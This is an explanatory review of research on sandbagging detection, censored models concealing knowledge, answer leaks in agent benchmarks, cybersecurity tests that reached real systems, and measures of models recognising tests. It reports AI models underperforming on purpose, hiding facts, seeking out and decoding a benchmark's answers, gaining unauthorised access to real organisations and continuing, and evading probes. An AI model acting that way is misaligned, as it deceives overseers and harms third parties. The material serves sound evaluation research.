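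The team also trained probes to detect deception, using activations recorded after telling a model to play an honest or a dishonest character. The probes correctly gave much higher readings for Cedar than for the reference model on many tests, but the team didn't trust them enough to act on this. Their doubts were reasonable, since Baobab's double negatives also set off the probes, and Oak's probes didn't work at all. Maple's readings looked high because the team had compared them with too narrow a set of ordinary conversations. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) notes more generally that probes behave differently from model to model and generalise poorly across types of deception.

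### One worked solution

In phase two, the blue team fine-tuned models many times on a stronger model's worked solution to one test problem and kept the version that improved most. Cedar's scores rose sharply on several tests, and the team changed its verdict. The team ran out of time to try this on the hacking puzzles. Later analysis showed that this training would have raised Oak's score on them by about 35 points, probably enough to catch Oak.

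Benign models sometimes improved too, which made the results harder to interpret. Baobab gained 10 points on the science questions, and the reference model gained 10 on part of the reasoning test. These gains were as large as the smallest difference that counted as sandbagging. Picking the version with the highest test score would also tend to exaggerate any improvement.

Tic-tac-toe shows most clearly why an improvement doesn't prove that a model was hiding something. After training on one winning game, most models won or drew nearly every time. Their opponent always played the same way, so the models could copy the moves from that game. The training had supplied the answer, as the dictionary did in the translation prompt.

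An auditor can reduce this problem by training a model on one test and checking it on another. Training Cedar on a solution to a science question raised its score on the hacking puzzles by 17 points. The solution is unlikely to have taught Cedar hacking, which suggests that Cedar already had the ability. This check fails on a model that hides only one ability, such as Oak, whose hacking score did not improve after training on other tests. Benign models can also transfer what they learn from one test to another. For example, training the reference model on one coding solution raised its reasoning score by 10 points.

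The researchers tried several other methods, most of them after the game, when everyone knew which models were sandbagging. Training the models to stop refusing harmful requests didn't recover any hidden ability. Adding random noise to the weights can sometimes disrupt concealment, but here the best noisy version improved by an average of 9% on tests where the models were sandbagging and 4% where they weren't. The researchers also broke the activations down into interpretable features. Some of Cedar's and Oak's features looked suspicious, but the strongest feature in the unmodified model was also about refusing requests.

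Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers fine-tune models on the test task before measuring dangerous abilities. This should remove underperformance whether or not anyone can identify the cause. They also call for research on making this training harder to resist, on more reliable probes, and on open-ended tasks where nobody can write a perfect answer to train on. The AI Security Institute's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection*, a blog post about the game, argues that detection still matters because a model that sandbags may deceive people in other ways. It adds that outside testers often lack the model access that the better methods require.

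Password-locked models may also be poor stand-ins for models that decide to underperform. In *auditing games for sandbagging paper*, a commentary on the study, Taylor and Bloom suggest that the game's models could have been unrealistically hard to detect. A model that had to decide when to underperform might need to reason about it in writing that a tester could read. But such a model might also resist retraining more than Cedar and Oak did.

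The blue team also tried to get the models to admit that they were sandbagging, but the sandbaggers incriminated themselves no more often than the benign models. Taylor and Bloom think that Cedar and Oak probably had no concept of themselves as sandbagging, because learning to imitate a weaker model may produce only a reflex. The red team had started on another model, Willow, that was more likely to have this concept, but didn't finish it in time. The game therefore doesn't show whether a model that knew it was hiding something would admit it.

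### Chinese models that censor what they know

Some publicly available models conceal knowledge even though no researcher built them to do so. Chinese developers train their models to avoid certain political subjects, such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests and the treatment of Uyghurs in Xinjiang. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, March 2026) used these models to test ways of recovering hidden facts and detecting false statements.

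They began with 960 questions on 12 subjects and kept the 100 that Qwen3-32B, a model from Alibaba, answered least accurately. They tuned their methods on ten and tested them on the other 90. To list the facts that a good answer should contain, they collected 20 answers to each question from GPT-4.1 mini. They kept more than 1,500 facts that appeared in at least three answers and that a second model, Gemini 3 Flash, had checked. Gemini 3 Flash also graded the censored models' answers.

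The first evidence that the models knew these facts was that they sometimes stated them. Qwen3-32B, for example, usually gave false answers about the Uyghurs but occasionally gave a true one. The team then brought out many more facts using methods that contained no information about the censored subjects. They fine-tuned the smaller Qwen3-VL-8B on general examples of honesty, which couldn't have taught it the facts, and asked it each question ten times. The share of facts that it stated more often than it contradicted rose from 26% to 73%.

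Two simpler methods also worked well. In one, the team dropped the usual chat format and had the model continue a document in which an unbiased AI answers the question. In the other, the prompt included 16 of the model's own truthful answers to unrelated questions. The table shows the effect of these examples. The honesty score runs from 0 to 100 and measures how accurate and complete an answer is.

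| Model | Honesty score: normal | With examples | Answers containing a falsehood: normal | With examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 42.8 | 66.1 | 36.6% | 20.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 17.2 | 25.8 | 45.4% | 48.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 15.3 | 76.9 | 37.6% | 13.1% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 26.9 | 74.6 | 43.9% | 17.7% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 27.1 | 50.5 | 43.8% | 31.0% |

No method brought a censored model to the level of GPT-4.1 mini, which scored 94.0 on the same questions, with falsehoods in 3.9% of its answers. Filling the prompt with ordinary chat also helped, so the examples may work by disrupting the habit of censorship rather than by encouraging honesty.

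The evidence that the models had this knowledge is strong overall, but some methods provide weaker evidence than others. A prompt that asks for an unbiased AI's answer hints at what kind of answer to give, so a model could guess some of what the government's critics would say. Fine-tuning on unrelated honesty examples doesn't have this problem. A good control would be to apply the same methods to a model trained without any text on these subjects and count how many of the facts it produces.

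After honesty fine-tuning, Qwen3-VL-8B still contradicted 20% of the listed facts and never mentioned another 7%. It might still have been hiding these facts, or it might never have learned them, since the list came from another company's model, which was trained on different text.

### Whether the censored models can spot their own falsehoods

The team tested lie detection on the censored models' ordinary answers. One method showed a model its own answer as if another model had written it, and asked whether the answer was accurate. Another asked the model directly whether its last answer had been inaccurate or biased. The team also trained a probe on activations from statements paired with instructions to be truthful or untruthful. The table shows how often each method flagged false answers and how often it wrongly flagged true ones.

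| Method | Qwen3-32B: false flagged | True flagged | Qwen3-VL-8B: false flagged | True flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini judges the answer | 89.8% | 6.1% | 99.1% | 6.5% |
| Model judges it as another model's | 80.9% | 8.3% | 95.5% | 29.0% |
| Model judges it as its own | 77.6% | 27.0% | 20.5% | 51.6% |
| Probe | 85.7% | 43.0% | 68.7% | 3.2% |

When Qwen3-32B judged its own answers presented as another model's, it was right 86% of the time (averaging its accuracy on true and false answers), not far below GPT-4.1 mini's 92%. It could often recognise a statement as false just after making it, which would be hard to explain if it lacked the relevant knowledge. Qwen3-VL-8B also did fairly well at this, but when asked about the answers as its own, it admitted fault more often after true answers than after false ones.

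Casademunt and colleagues left out answers that were partly right and partly wrong, which made the task easier. They also measured only whether a model could recognise a false statement. A model can do that without knowing that its developer trained it to make such statements.

### Reading which answer a model recognises

*A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (Hiskias Dingeto, StackOne Technologies, September 2026) adapts another forensic test, the Concealed Information Test, to language models. In the original test, an examiner shows a suspect a true detail of a crime among plausible false ones and looks for a stronger physical response to the true one. Dingeto instead looks for a difference in a model's activations as it reads the possible answers to a multiple-choice question.

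The method starts with questions that the model answers correctly when it has no reason to conceal anything. For each option, it records the activations at the option's last token, in one layer of the model. It then calculates

w = average of (x_correct − average x_wrong)

where *x* is the list of activations for an option and the outer average runs over all these questions. The result, *w*, is the direction that separates right options from wrong ones. On a new question, the method multiplies each option's activations by the corresponding numbers in *w* and adds up the results. The option with the highest total is the one the model appears to recognise.

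Suppose there are only two activations and *w* is (2, −1). For a question about the capital of Australia, the activations are (1, 1) for Sydney, (3, 1) for Canberra, (2, 3) for Melbourne and (0, 2) for Perth. The totals are 1, 5, 1 and −2, so the readout picks Canberra, even if the model answers "Sydney".

The recognition score is the share of questions on which the readout picks the correct option, averaged so that each option position counts equally. With four options, chance is 0.25. The score on questions the model doesn't know is a more useful baseline, and is usually a little above chance.

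| Model | Treatment | Recognition | Baseline for unknown questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | Training to conceal answers | 0.85 | 0.30 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Password lock, by another team | 0.93 | About 0.30 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Circuit breaking, by another team | 0.90 | About 0.30 |
| Gemma 2 9B | RMU unlearning | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | RMU unlearning | 0.36 | 0.35 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | NPO unlearning | 0.38 | 0.35 |

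Training Gemma to conceal its answers left recognition high, at 0.85 on MMLU questions. On a separate set of WMDP questions, the unlearning method RMU lowered recognition from 0.85 almost to the baseline. The readout therefore distinguished a model that was concealing its answers from one that apparently couldn't give them.

The separation wasn't always this clear. Zephyr-7B's score fell from 0.91 to 0.46 after RMU, but only to 0.51 after NPO. In a variant where Gemma learned to imitate a weaker model, its recognition score on concealed answers was 0.63. The 95% confidence interval for Gemma's score after RMU runs from 0.30 to 0.49, so some recognition could have remained.

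The readout is also less reliable for individual questions than for averages. Dingeto built a detector that flags a question when the answer the model seems to recognise differs from the one it gives. For the Gemma model trained to conceal, the detector would rank a concealed answer as more suspicious than an unknown one 72% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. For the other team's password-locked model, the figure was 89%. The detector also needs a copy of the model from before the training that may have taught it to conceal, and an outside auditor may not have one.

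### Whether an unreadable fact is gone

A low recognition score doesn't show that a fact is gone from the weights. In the study, knowledge counts as erased if no prompt, password or trigger can recover it, even though light fine-tuning may restore some of it. Shilov and colleagues' results for RMU also suggest that fine-tuning may do this.

RMU could also lower the score without removing the knowledge, because it pushes activations towards a single target and may blur the differences between options that the readout measures. This can't fully explain the low scores, since NPO doesn't target activations and had nearly the same effect on Qwen2.5-7B. The readout hadn't simply stopped working, either. When Dingeto used RMU to remove only cybersecurity knowledge, recognition fell to 0.34 on that subject but only from 0.91 to 0.68 on biology.

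How strongly a low score suggests that a model has lost a fact depends on what else could cause that score. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of a group of models have lost a fact completely and the other half still have it. The readout finds nothing in 95% of the models that have lost it. If the other models are merely refusing to state the fact, the readout might find nothing in 10% of them, so a blank result would raise the probability of real loss from 50% to about 90%. But if training has suppressed the fact in the other models, as RMU may do, the readout might find nothing in 90% of them, and a blank result would raise the probability only to about 51%.

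In the study, Dingeto trained one model specifically to evade the readout. Its recognition score fell to 0.34, close to the baseline of 0.31, but it still answered about 71% of questions correctly when given its trigger. Without the trigger, it got only 11% right, far below the 25% expected from guessing. The forensic psychologists' test would therefore have shown that it knew the answers, although the more sophisticated readout missed this.

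Fine-tuning is a useful further check because it can reveal knowledge that prompts and the readout can't reach. According to *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (2026), anyone with access to the weights can already use fine-tuning to bring out hidden abilities. An auditor could avoid simply teaching the missing facts by using Deeb and Roger's method, which trains the model on some removed facts and tests it on others. If the model still couldn't recall the others, it would be more likely that the knowledge was gone, but a different training method might still recover it.

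The evidence an auditor needs therefore depends on what users can do with the model. Greenblatt and colleagues deliberately defined what a model possesses to exclude abilities that only fine-tuning can bring out. That may be acceptable for a model on a company's own servers, if users can only send it prompts. For an open-weight model, the auditor also has to ask how much fine-tuning would restore the knowledge.

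## BrowseComp: limiting what a model can look up during a test

A model scores too low on a test if it hides what it knows and too high if it finds the answers online. Finding answers online has become a bigger problem because developers now often test models as *agents*, which work on a task over many steps and can search the web, open pages and run programs. Testers can't measure how well a model searches if they turn off its web access, so they leave it on and try to block the pages that contain the answers.

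BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions from OpenAI, tests whether an agent can find obscure facts online. In March 2026, Anthropic reported that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had reached some of its BrowseComp answers in unintended ways. In two cases, the model worked out which test it was taking and decoded the answers.

### How answers leak, and how testers block them

Test questions end up online because researchers quote them in papers, share the full set on data sites, and publish the code that runs the test. Students and forum users then copy them elsewhere. *Search-Time Data Contamination* (Han, Mankikar and colleagues, 2025) introduced the term *search-time contamination* for cases where an agent's search turns up a test question, or a near copy, together with its answer. The agent can then copy the answer instead of working it out. The paper reports that on three common benchmarks, agents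 found copies of the test with its answers on Hugging Face for about 3% of questions. When the team blocked that site, accuracy on those questions fell.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 prints the blocklist of 27 patterns that the company used for another test, Humanity's Last Exam, which has 2,500 very difficult academic questions. The software converts each web address to lower case, removes the slashes, and blocks the page if any pattern appears in the address. Some patterns cover whole sites, including Hugging Face and several homework-help sites, while others cover a single page, such as one discussion on Hacker News.

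This method checks only the address, so a blog post that quotes a question will get through if its address matches no pattern. The pattern "last-exam" would also block a student's harmless page about preparing for a last exam, and blocking all of Hugging Face removes plenty of legitimate technical material. Someone also has to discover each leak before adding it to the list.

So Anthropic also had Claude Sonnet 4.5 read every transcript of the exam and flag those where the model seemed to have taken an answer from a page about the exam. People checked the flagged transcripts and marked the answers wrong in confirmed cases. A leaked answer that Sonnet missed would still count as correct. Later in February, an improved check caught three more cases, and the score fell from 53.1% to 53.0%.

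Test makers can publish the answers in scrambled form, as OpenAI did for BrowseComp, so that search engines don't index them as readable text. They can also put a *canary string*, a unique piece of marker text, in the test files. *Recent Advances in Large Langauge Model Benchmarks against Data Contamination* (2025) explains that developers can search their training data for the marker and remove whatever contains it. If a finished model reproduces the marker, it has probably memorised part of the test.

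Canary strings work only if developers look for them and act on what they find, so they don't protect against a developer who wants a higher score. They also fail when someone copies a question without the string. A canary string doesn't by itself stop an agent from opening a page during a test, although a tester could screen pages for it.

A more drastic measure is to replace the web with a fixed set of documents. *BrowseComp-Plus* (2025) provides about 100,000 documents for BrowseComp questions, including the evidence needed to answer them and many distracting pages. Every agent searches the same collection, and the testers know what is in it. But an agent's score no longer shows how well it handles the live web.

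Blocklists and fixed libraries don't affect what a model already has in its weights. The Decoder's *AI search agents often confirm what they already know* describes a study that tested eleven models without their search tools. One of them, MiniMax M2.5, still answered 44.5% of BrowseComp questions. It may have memorised test answers or known the facts, but either way its score with search switched on would not measure searching alone. The study's own benchmark, LiveBrowseComp, is meant to avoid this problem by using time-bound questions that its makers keep updating.

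### Eleven flagged answers

Anthropic tested Opus 4.6 on BrowseComp in two ways. In the single-agent setup, one copy of the model did all the work. In the multi-agent setup, a coordinating copy divided the task among other copies, which could search, open pages and run code. On 6 March 2026, Anthropic lowered both scores after a better check of the transcripts flagged more unintended solutions.

| | Multi-agent | Single-agent |
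|---|---|---|
| Answers flagged | 11 (0.87% of 1,266) | 3 (0.24%) |
| What Anthropic did | Updated the blocklist and ran the questions again | Marked the answers wrong |
| Correct answers lost | 3 | 3 |
| Original score | 86.81% | 83.97% |
| Corrected score | 86.57% | 83.73% |

Both scores fell by three questions, but Anthropic was more lenient with the multi-agent result. It let the model retry the 11 flagged multi-agent questions, and the model answered eight correctly. If Anthropic had marked all 11 wrong, as it did with the three single-agent answers, the multi-agent score would have been 85.9%. A second attempt seems fair if the aim is to estimate what the model can do without the leaks, and eight out of 11 is not far below its usual success rate. But Anthropic re-checked only its best single-agent result, so its results for other single-agent settings could include similar answers.

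The multi-agent version may have run into more leaks because several copies were searching, but it is hard to be sure with such small numbers. If both versions were equally prone to the problem, a split at least as uneven as 11 to 3 would still happen about 6% of the time.

Nine of the 11 multi-agent cases were ordinary leaks, and in the other two the model went looking for the test. The system card's list of corrections doesn't describe the nine individually, but an ordinary leak can happen without the model suspecting that it is being tested, because the answer can turn up in a normal search.

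### What made the model suspicious

The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 saw through an AI test, cracked the encryption* describes those two runs. The model first searched for the answer in the normal way. In one run, it processed about 30 million tokens from dozens of platforms in twelve languages. After hundreds of failed searches, it started to consider where the question had come from.

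Anthropic attributes the suspicion to the question's "extremely specific nature". An invented question in this style might ask for the title of a conference paper whose first author once coached a school chess team and whose second author grew up on an island. Few people would need to know that, but the question has a single answer that a tester can easily check. The model wrote that the question might come from GAIA, another benchmark for agents. It also considered that the question might be unanswerable, as a test of whether an AI would admit it couldn't find an answer. After ruling out GAIA, it identified BrowseComp, obtained the scrambled answers and decoded them. In one run it confirmed the decoded answer with an ordinary web search, and in the other it submitted the answer directly.

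The model attempted the same thing on 16 other questions, but technical obstacles such as login requirements stopped it. In four cases, the model stopped looking for the answer, searched only for the benchmark, and never gave a usable reply.

The model decoded the answers in two of 1,266 cases, or 0.16%, and tried to in 18, or 1.4%. The Decoder gives the rates for this behaviour as 0.87% and 0.24%, but those percentages match the 11 and three flagged answers, which include the ordinary leaks. The model may have suspected a test in more than 18 cases, since that count excludes any run in which it had the suspicion but kept searching normally. The 1.4% is also not a general rate of evaluation awareness, because all 1,266 questions came from a test.

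In both successful cases, the model recognised that it was being tested, which is different from recognising a restriction on what it could look up. Anthropic already had a blocklist to update, so some restriction was in place. But an agent that can't open a page may have no way to tell whether a tester blocked the page or the site is down. To find out whether a model can notice a blocklist, researchers could run the same questions with and without one, ask the model each time whether anyone was screening its results, and compare its answers.

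The case also bears on the proposal to remove text about AI testing from training data. The model seems to have thought of GAIA because it had learned about benchmarks in training. Without that knowledge, a model might have taken longer to suspect that its question came from a benchmark, or might never have suspected it. If it did suspect this, it could still have looked benchmarks up.

### The public key and the missing rule

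flyingpenguin's *Anthropic Says AI Cracked Encryption! The Key Was in the Lock*, a blog post, objects to the claim that the model "decrypted" anything. OpenAI had published the key beside the scrambled data, so the post compares the protection to a locked door with the key still in it. It argues that the scrambling could only keep answers out of search engines, and that the measures which actually restricted access did stop the model.

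That is a fair criticism of the word, because decoding text with a public key isn't hard for a model that can program. The case still matters to testers, because nobody had told the model which benchmark the question came from, and it found out by examining the question and searching. flyingpenguin concedes that the way the model got around simple controls is interesting.

The model also hadn't broken a rule, which suggests that the main problem was the test's design. The Decoder reports that Anthropic does not treat the behaviour as a security problem, because nobody had told the model to limit its search. Anthropic is still concerned about how far a model might go to finish a long and difficult task.

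An answer copied from the key doesn't measure skill at finding obscure facts, whether or not there was a rule against looking for it. But the lack of a rule matters a lot when judging the model's conduct, and this case can't show what the model would have done if someone had forbidden it to look. A tester could find out by rerunning the 18 questions on which the model tried to find the benchmark, this time with an instruction not to look for test materials. If it still looked, that would be much more worrying.

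### How much leaks raise scores

In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (June 2026), Wang, Zhang and colleagues measured the effect of leaks on six sets of medical questions. They mainly studied Tongyi Deep Research, an agent whose searches and written reasoning they could read in full. They distinguished three levels of leakage and used a different method to detect each.

| Level | What the agent comes across | How the team detected it |
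|---|---|---|
| Benchmark metadata | A search result whose address points to a benchmark, a data-sharing site or an exam site | Matching addresses against a list of patterns |
| Question context | A page with the question's wording or source passage, but no answer | Measuring how much of the question appears on the page |
| Explicit answer | A page with both the question and its answer | Asking another model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, to judge the page |

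To detect a question's wording on a page, they calculated

overlap = length of the longest run of text shared with the page / length of the question

If a question has 200 characters and the page repeats 180 of them in a row, the overlap is 0.9. To check how well the method detected answers, the researchers compared its results with human judgements on one question set, Medbullets. Everything it flagged there was a real leak, and it caught 83.3% of the leaks that people had found. On another set, MedQA, people checked only the flagged cases and confirmed about 95% of them.

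The metadata level is the weakest evidence of the three. The team treats it as a sign that the agent is looking for the benchmark. But a search for a medical fact can also bring up a link to Hugging Face or an exam site, so such a link doesn't show that the agent suspected a test.

The next table gives the agent's accuracy on each set. The last column covers only the questions where no search result pointed to a benchmark or a related site.

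| Question set | Questions | Answer leaked | Accuracy without search | Accuracy with search | With search, no benchmark links |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 1,273 | 2.7% | 89.0% | 91.3% | 92.8% |
| MedMCQA | 2,089 | 24.3% | 72.5% | 87.3% | 90.2% |
| MMLU, medical | 544 | 7.7% | 92.0% | 94.9% | 94.2% |
| MedXpertQA | 2,450 | 0.9% | 28.5% | 40.6% | 37.6% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, medical | 149 | 2.0% | 15.4% | 24.8% | 20.8% |
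| Medbullets | 298 | 3.0% | 73.2% | 76.2% | 74.4% |

Wang and colleagues conclude that contamination can inflate scores by up to 4%. The figure apparently comes from Humanity's Last Exam, where the agent's accuracy was 24.8% overall and 20.8% on the questions without benchmark links. This is weak evidence. The agent correctly answered 16 of the 77 questions without such links and 21 of the 72 with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The team detected leaked answers for only three of the 149 questions, so copying those answers could have added at most two percentage points. On MedQA and MedMCQA, the agent did better on the questions without benchmark links.

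MedMCQA is more informative because nearly a quarter of its answers leaked. The agent was right on about 95% of the questions with leaked answers and 85% of the others. If it would have done equally well on both groups without the leaks, they raised its score by about 2.5 points. Its overall accuracy without search was 72.5%, and if it would have scored only that on the leaked questions, the leaks raised its score by more than five points. The true figure depends on how hard the leaked questions were, and widely copied exam questions may be easier than average.

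Comparing the agent's answers to the same questions before and after it found a leaked answer avoids that difficulty. On MedMCQA, its current answer was correct 19% of the time just before the leak and 79% just after. Some of the increase is artificial, because the team counted the agent as wrong if it hadn't yet answered. Even so, the increase is large, and the agent often abandoned its earlier reasoning as soon as it found the leak.

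Frequent leaks don't always raise a score much. Gemini Deep Research opened pages containing both the question and the answer for 60 of 100 MedQA questions, but it scored 97% without search and 99% with it, so there was little room for improvement. Restricting the sources doesn't always prevent leaks. Valyu Deep Research, which seems to search curated collections such as the medical database PubMed, had no leaks on MedQA but a 78% leakage rate on PubMedQA, whose questions come from PubMed articles.

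Wang and colleagues recommend testing all agents in the same isolated library, publishing full records of what the agents searched for, and requiring people to register before downloading a benchmark. They studied only medical questions, so their percentages may not apply to BrowseComp. Medical exam questions have circulated on study sites for years, while BrowseComp's makers at least scrambled the answers.

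### Tests that were not sealed off

Some tests are supposed to have no internet connection, especially those that ask a model to break into computers on a practice network. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations during such tests. Anthropic and its testing partner had assumed that the practice networks were sealed off, and the prompts told the models so, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Anthropic found the incidents by reviewing 141,006 past test runs, after OpenAI disclosed in July that its own models had escaped an isolated test and reached the systems of Hugging Face. The Office of Rep. Casar, a US congressman, criticised Anthropic in a letter because the earliest of the three incidents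 had gone undetected for about three months. Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January, that its first review had missed. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, acknowledged that the company had relied largely on a single layer of defence. Anthropic now requires a check of the isolation before each evaluation, live monitoring that can end a run, and prompts that state limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of as facts about the test. The July disclosure said that the models had mostly believed the real systems were part of the exercise, though it also reported that one model recognised a real target and carried on. By the end of August, Anthropic considered it an open question what the models had known. In a later assessment, Anthropic said it should not have made such strong claims about the models'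 beliefs based only on what they wrote. It had re-run parts of the most serious case, involving Claude Mythos 5, with clearer signs that the internet was real. The model still took harmful actions and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Measurements of its activations gave only weak hints that it might not have believed what it wrote.

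## EvalDetectBench: measuring whether models recognise a test

Anthropic had trouble working out what its models had believed during the cybersecurity tests, partly because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. Researchers can instead show a model a conversation and ask whether it came from a test. EvalDetectBench, a benchmark released in September 2026 by the research programme LASR Labs and the UK AI Security Institute, does this with hundreds of conversations.

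### Earlier measurements

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) traces the subject back to 2024, when Claude 3 Opus wrote during a task that someone might have inserted a passage as a joke or to check its attention. That year, Laine and colleagues published the Situational Awareness Dataset, which covers seven aspects of situational awareness. For one of them, models had to tell tests from ordinary use based on short excerpts of text.

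In 2025, Needham and colleagues built a benchmark that measures only whether models recognise a test, using 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources. Nine leading models classified each transcript as a test or as *deployment*, meaning ordinary use. The highest AUROC was 0.83 overall and 0.95 for transcripts of agents carrying out tasks.

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well a set of scores separates two groups. Here it is the probability that a randomly chosen test gets a higher score than a randomly chosen ordinary conversation, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Suppose a model scores three tests at 0.8, 0.6 and 0.2, and two ordinary conversations at 0.4 and 0. The test has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs (the exception is 0.2 against 0.4), so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

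AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. If a leading question added 0.2 to every score, the AUROC would still be 0.83. But a tester who counted every score above 0.5 as "test" would see accuracy fall from four out of five to three out of five, because one ordinary conversation would now score 0.6. Li and colleagues chose AUROC because asking about tests may make a model more likely to answer "test". AUROC only partly corrects for this, because the question might raise some scores more than others and so change their order.

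### How EvalDetectBench works

The benchmark measures evaluation awareness only as a capability. It doesn't measure whether a model would consider, unprompted, whether it is being tested, or whether it would act on its conclusion.

The main set has 746 transcripts, of which 413 come from 29 tests, including BrowseComp and WMDP-Bio. Each model first takes the agentic tests itself, so those transcripts reflect its own behaviour. The other 333 are meant to show ordinary use and include coding sessions and chatbot conversations that users have made public.

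Some of the labels are debatable. The "ordinary" group includes 20 of Anthropic's red-team prompts, which people write to try to make a model misbehave and which are arguably tests. The benchmark Real Toxicity Prompts supplies material to both groups. A model would lose marks for recognising these "ordinary" items as tests.

After each transcript, the model answers a few questions from a list of 20, each with two possible answers. Seventeen ask directly about testing. The other three look for indirect signs, for example by asking whether a subtly wrong answer would hurt anyone in the real world. With *K* questions, the transcript's score is

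P(eval) = (1/K) × Σ vₖ

where vₖ is 1 if the answer to question *k* points to a test and 0 if it doesn't. The team calls these "probe questions", but they have nothing to do with the probes that read a model's activations.

Needham and colleagues had chosen five questions for their performance and cost on GPT-4.1, then used them for every model. Li and colleagues found that models respond differently to the wording. In one transcript, the task was to build a profit-and-loss spreadsheet, and the prompt warned that someone would grade the final message. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro took the warning as a clear sign of a test, while GPT-5.4 reasoned that real work also gets reviewed. On some realistic work tasks, GPT-5.4 almost never answered "test" when asked about the motive behind the request, but usually did when asked where the request came from.

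The team therefore used a fifth of the transcripts to find the best combination of up to five questions for each model. This raised AUROC by as much as 0.08, although three of six models gained nothing. With 21,699 possible combinations and only about 130 transcripts for choosing among them, a combination could look good by luck. In a separate check, however, the chosen questions also did well on transcripts that weren't used to choose them.

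| Model | Released | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | October 2025 | 0.76 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | February 2026 | 0.88 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 0.89 |
| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | 0.78 |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 0.80 |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 0.83 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | June 2025 | 0.76 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | February 2026 | 0.87 |
| Four open-weight models | December 2025 to March 2026 | 0.78–0.81 |

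Each company's newer models did better than its older ones, though Haiku is also Anthropic's smaller line. None of the models is more recent than March 2026.

A model can have a high AUROC and still raise many false alarms. In a side experiment on ordinary coding sessions, six models answered "test" to about half of the questions. For a safety tester, false alarms matter less than a model's ability to tell tests from real use, because a model that suspected a test everywhere would have no reason to behave differently in real use.

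The same experiment showed a bias in the measurement. All six models rated sessions with Claude Opus 4.5 as the most like ordinary use, and which model was in the transcript explained about 11% of the variation in scores. The main cause was apparently the style of the replies. When the judging models wrote their own replies to the same users' opening requests, the requests originally sent to Opus 4.5 looked the most like tests. Li and colleagues partly corrected for the bias by adjusting for differences between groups of transcripts, which raised AUROC by 0.03 to 0.07. The table shows the uncorrected figures.

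EvalDetectBench has no human baseline. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) cites a human AUROC of 0.819 from Needham's benchmark, but that benchmark used different transcripts, so Opus 4.6's 0.89 doesn't show that it recognises tests better than people do. EvalDetectBench also doesn't report how well a simple program would do using only a transcript's length or layout.

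Li and colleagues treat their scores as an upper limit on what a model would notice unprompted. That seems reasonable, since the question draws the model's attention to whether it is being tested, and the model can read the whole transcript before answering. But the upper limit assumes that the model answers honestly. A model could hide its awareness by answering at random, and nobody has tested for this.

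### Answers, reasoning and activations

Researchers can also look for evaluation awareness in what a model writes unprompted, usually in its reasoning. This can give a very different result from asking the model directly. The UK AI Security Institute tried both methods on three Claude models, using simulated situations in which a model could sabotage safety research. Anthropic published the results in the system card for Opus 4.6.

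| Model | Mentioned a test unprompted | Picked the test from a pair of conversations | Recognised a single conversation as a test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 11.4% | 62% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 11.0% | 72% | 12.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.3% | 80% | 45.5% |

Opus 4.6 was the best of the three at recognising the tests and the least likely to mention them. A tester who only read its reasoning would have concluded that evaluation awareness had fallen sharply. (The last column is hard to interpret without knowing how often each model also called real conversations tests.)

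Most studies that count models' unprompted remarks about being tested find few of them. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026), the rate stayed below 5% in every condition for 11 of 15 models. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) also reports an extremely low rate, but warns that models are probably sometimes aware of a test without saying so. Companies often publish only summaries of a model's reasoning, and *Value Leakage* (2026) notes that these summaries may leave such remarks out.

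The rate also depends heavily on the test and on the model's training. Li and colleagues report that Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, saw Claude 3.7 Sonnet reason about being in a test in up to a third of some runs. Anthropic reported that the rate for Sonnet 4.5 rose from 20% to 80% during training, while the AI Security Institute found a rate of 11.4% in its own tests.

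A probe uses the model's activations instead of what it writes. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* built a probe for each of six open-weight models from 16 pairs of prompts. The prompts in each pair differed only in framing, such as "You are talking to a real user" versus "You are talking to an AI evaluator". Averaging the differences in activations gave a direction from "test" to "real use". The paper then checked whether this direction separated ordinary chatbot requests from questions in MASK, a test of honesty. Every model had at least one layer where the AUROC was above 0.7, but the probe did no better than chance at many other layers.

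The same models rarely mentioned a test. Another model judged that at least 93.9% of each model's responses to MASK showed no sign of awareness. The probe's readings were also poor predictors of which responses did show it. The correlation never exceeded 0.19, where 1 is a perfect match, and for most of the models a random direction predicted about as well. But with so few such responses, a strong correlation would have been hard to find with any measure.

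The researchers got a clearer result when they pushed the activations towards the "test" side, which made several of the models mention tests more often. In one small model, Qwen3-8B, the average rating for stated awareness rose by about 1.5 points on a 0 to 3 scale. The direction therefore has some influence on what a model writes about tests, even though readings taken without intervention don't predict those remarks.

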